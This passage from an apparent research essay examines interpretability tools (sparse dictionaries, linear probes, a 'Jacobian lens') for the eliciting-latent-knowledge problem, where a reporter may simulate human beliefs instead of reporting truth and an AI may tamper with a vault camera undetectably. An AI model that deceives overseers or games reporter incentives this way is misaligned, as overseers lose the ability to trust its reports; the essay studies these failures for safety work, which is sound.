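Researchers often adjust a dictionary's level of detail by hand. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, draws a graph of how latents influence one another as a model processes a prompt, and analysts group related latents into larger units. A participant in the discussion with Marks welcomed this willingness to adjust the units by hand, because it means giving up the idea that the dictionary reveals a "true basis".

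Grouping makes a graph readable, but the groups reflect the analysts' own concepts. One analyst might group latents by topic and another might group the same latents by grammatical role, and both graphs could be accurate. Analysts can test a group by changing all its latents together and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the group's label. This test can expose a bad group, but it can't show that the grouping is the only good one.

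Hu and colleagues studied a similar question without case-by-case grouping. They compared their representational atoms with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe concepts using small units of meaning called sememes. Only a small subset of atoms matched a complete sememe. Most sememes were spread over several atoms, often from different layers, and combinations of atoms matched them much better than single atoms did. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer components from which human concepts can be assembled.

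If so, atoms refine sememes, and different dictionaries should agree on questions about sememes. But several atoms could also cover a sememe while extending beyond it, as the rotated latents on the rail cover the vault and some of the space outside. Measuring how often each atom fires outside the sememe it helps to represent would be a good test. It would also help to run a control with arbitrary categories of the same size, because a researcher who can choose from more than 100,000 atoms will find some combination that fits almost anything.

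The combinations also picked out meanings that HowNet's annotations omit but that people judged consistent with the sememe. Some mismatches may therefore come from gaps in those annotations. However, people made these judgements after the match, and someone who already knows the sememe may find a connection too easily.

### One question at a time

A translator doesn't have to work through a list of units, although the argument from granularity assumes that it does. To answer whether the diamond is in the vault, it only needs to distinguish inside from outside. A linear probe learns such a distinction directly from the activations. If activations represent the rail as a circle, one straight line separates the half inside the vault from the half outside, however a dictionary divides the circle. Christiano and colleagues also consider this approach, and suggest that a reporter could answer just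 one kind of question, or even a single precise question.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) show how much can be done with a short list of chosen distinctions. In the GPT-2 small task where they had found splitting, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names first appear. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences.

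Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average gave a good approximation of the activations at several points in the network. GPT-2 could still do the task when the researchers substituted these approximations, and did much worse when they removed them. They could also edit the attributes separately by changing one direction at a time.

Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial, since not every set approximates the activations well, and none of the alternatives they tried did better than the set they chose. This limits the argument from granularity, because the network's behaviour can show that one set of human concepts describes a task better than another, even without a complete inventory of units. But the study relied on earlier work that had traced the mechanism for this task, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right attributes can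 take substantial effort each time.

### Where the labels run out

A probe also needs labelled examples, which people can provide for "Is this sentence about a living room?" but not for tampering they cannot detect. A probe trained on cases people can label may have learned what people believe (a human simulator) instead of what is true (a direct translator), and success on those cases does not show which. Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to get better labels, such as asking a person who operates the vault to label their own attempts at deception, but argue that each could still fail if the AI system exploits something no person understands.

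A dictionary has a potential advantage here because researchers can train it without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a modest example in a standard collection of sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a classifier based on a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe or a classifier with 128 latents did. All three were about equally accurate on the whole collection. The single-latent classifier may have been less able to copy errors in its training labels because it had only one latent to adjust. However, this result comes from one dataset and relies on language models as judges.

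Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability comes from cases where no data isolates the process people want to examine. One of his examples is separating "tell the person what they think is correct" from "tell the person what I think is correct", which is close to the difference between a human simulator and a direct translator. If a dictionary had latents for the person's beliefs, researchers could switch them off and see whether the answer changed. But they would have to find all of these latents, including any narrower one that had absorbed part of the meaning.

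Marks and his colleagues used this approach to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, without using gender labels. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than they had thought.

Fine-grained units also make a correct translation harder to select, even if one exists. One way to avoid the human simulator is to prefer the simpler reporter, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question. But those definitions get longer as the network's concepts move further from ours. Naming one latent in a dictionary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so a plain list of ten latents takes 170 bits and a list of 100,000 takes 1.7 million. The human simulator's length does not depend on how finely the predictor divides the world, so once the definitions are long enough, a preference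 for simplicity selects the simulator. How long they get depends on how orderly the network's units are, because a regular pattern, such as a grid of points, can have a much shorter definition than a list.

Rewarding reporters for using the predictor's internal state doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more with that state. A reporter could pass without translating the state, by using it as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

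### Reading activations out in words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that identifies what a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. The method needs neither a learned dictionary nor labels for each concept. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, it works by measuring each activation's average causal effect on later output across many contexts. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

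Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the representations that the method finds. They report that a model can name the contents of the J-space, deliberately keep them active, and use them in reasoning steps that it doesn't write out. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. In a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as a reportable part of the representations in a band of intermediate layers.

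A language model outputs tokens, so the lens should describe activations at the level of words and word fragments that the model can produce. The model's vocabulary sets this level of detail, not a dictionary size that a researcher chose. The lens can also describe an activation at several levels at once, because the activation can make both "dog" and "labrador" more likely. But a distinction without a short name, such as the one between base64 strings that encode text and those that encode other data, may not appear as a single item.

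The J-space is only part of what the model represents. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. Much of its processing therefore takes place elsewhere, and the model may have information that doesn't appear in the readout. In the diamond example, finding a word such as "fake" in the readout while the model answers "safe" would be valuable evidence, but not finding one would be weaker evidence that the diamond is safe. The lens also measures what a model is disposed to say, and Christiano and colleagues warned that a model's words may be predictions of what a person would say.

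### Concepts that people lack

Some of the network's distinctions may have no human counterpart. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the camera that relies on a fact about transistors unknown to science. A direct translator would not have to explain the attack, because people could reject the plan if the translator answered only that the camera no longer shows the real room. For this purpose, only the consequences need a human description, and they will often have one because people ask about things they care about.

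This works less well if the network predicts the video without representing the diamond's location in any form a translator can use. In another of their examples, an AI system makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar laws about how ideas spread through societies, without modeling what individual people want or believe. Someone who asks what a particular person believes would need a translation from a higher level to a lower one. The laws might not determine the answer, just as an average does not determine the numbers it was calculated from.

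A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to label, but a dictionary can present unfamiliar patterns for people to study. Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64-encoded text began as such a pattern. Other latents may never get a short name, but people could still use them if they could describe when each one fires and how it changes the output, much as a translator can explain a foreign word in a sentence when it has no equivalent.

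### Borderline cases

Human concepts also have unclear boundaries. If the diamond lies across the vault's threshold, or if someone has replaced half of it with glass, people may disagree about whether "the diamond is in the vault". No discovery about the network's units would settle what they should mean by the phrase. Two careful people may also disagree about whether a request shows harmful intent. In such cases, a translator can only follow one usage or report the disagreement.

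Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside by counting an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong, the question concerns something concrete, and the model has the information to answer correctly. On the circular rail, the errors of the rotated dictionary with 100 latents would not count as failures if people treat the last 10 centimetres on either side of a wall as borderline. The errors of the rotated dictionary with four latents would still count, because they extend 2.5 metres from the walls. So would those of a general latent that stays off when the diamond is in its display case.

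Extra detail can help when a case is borderline. A translator that has finer distinctions could report that half of the diamond is past the door, and the person who asked could then decide whether that counts as being in the vault.
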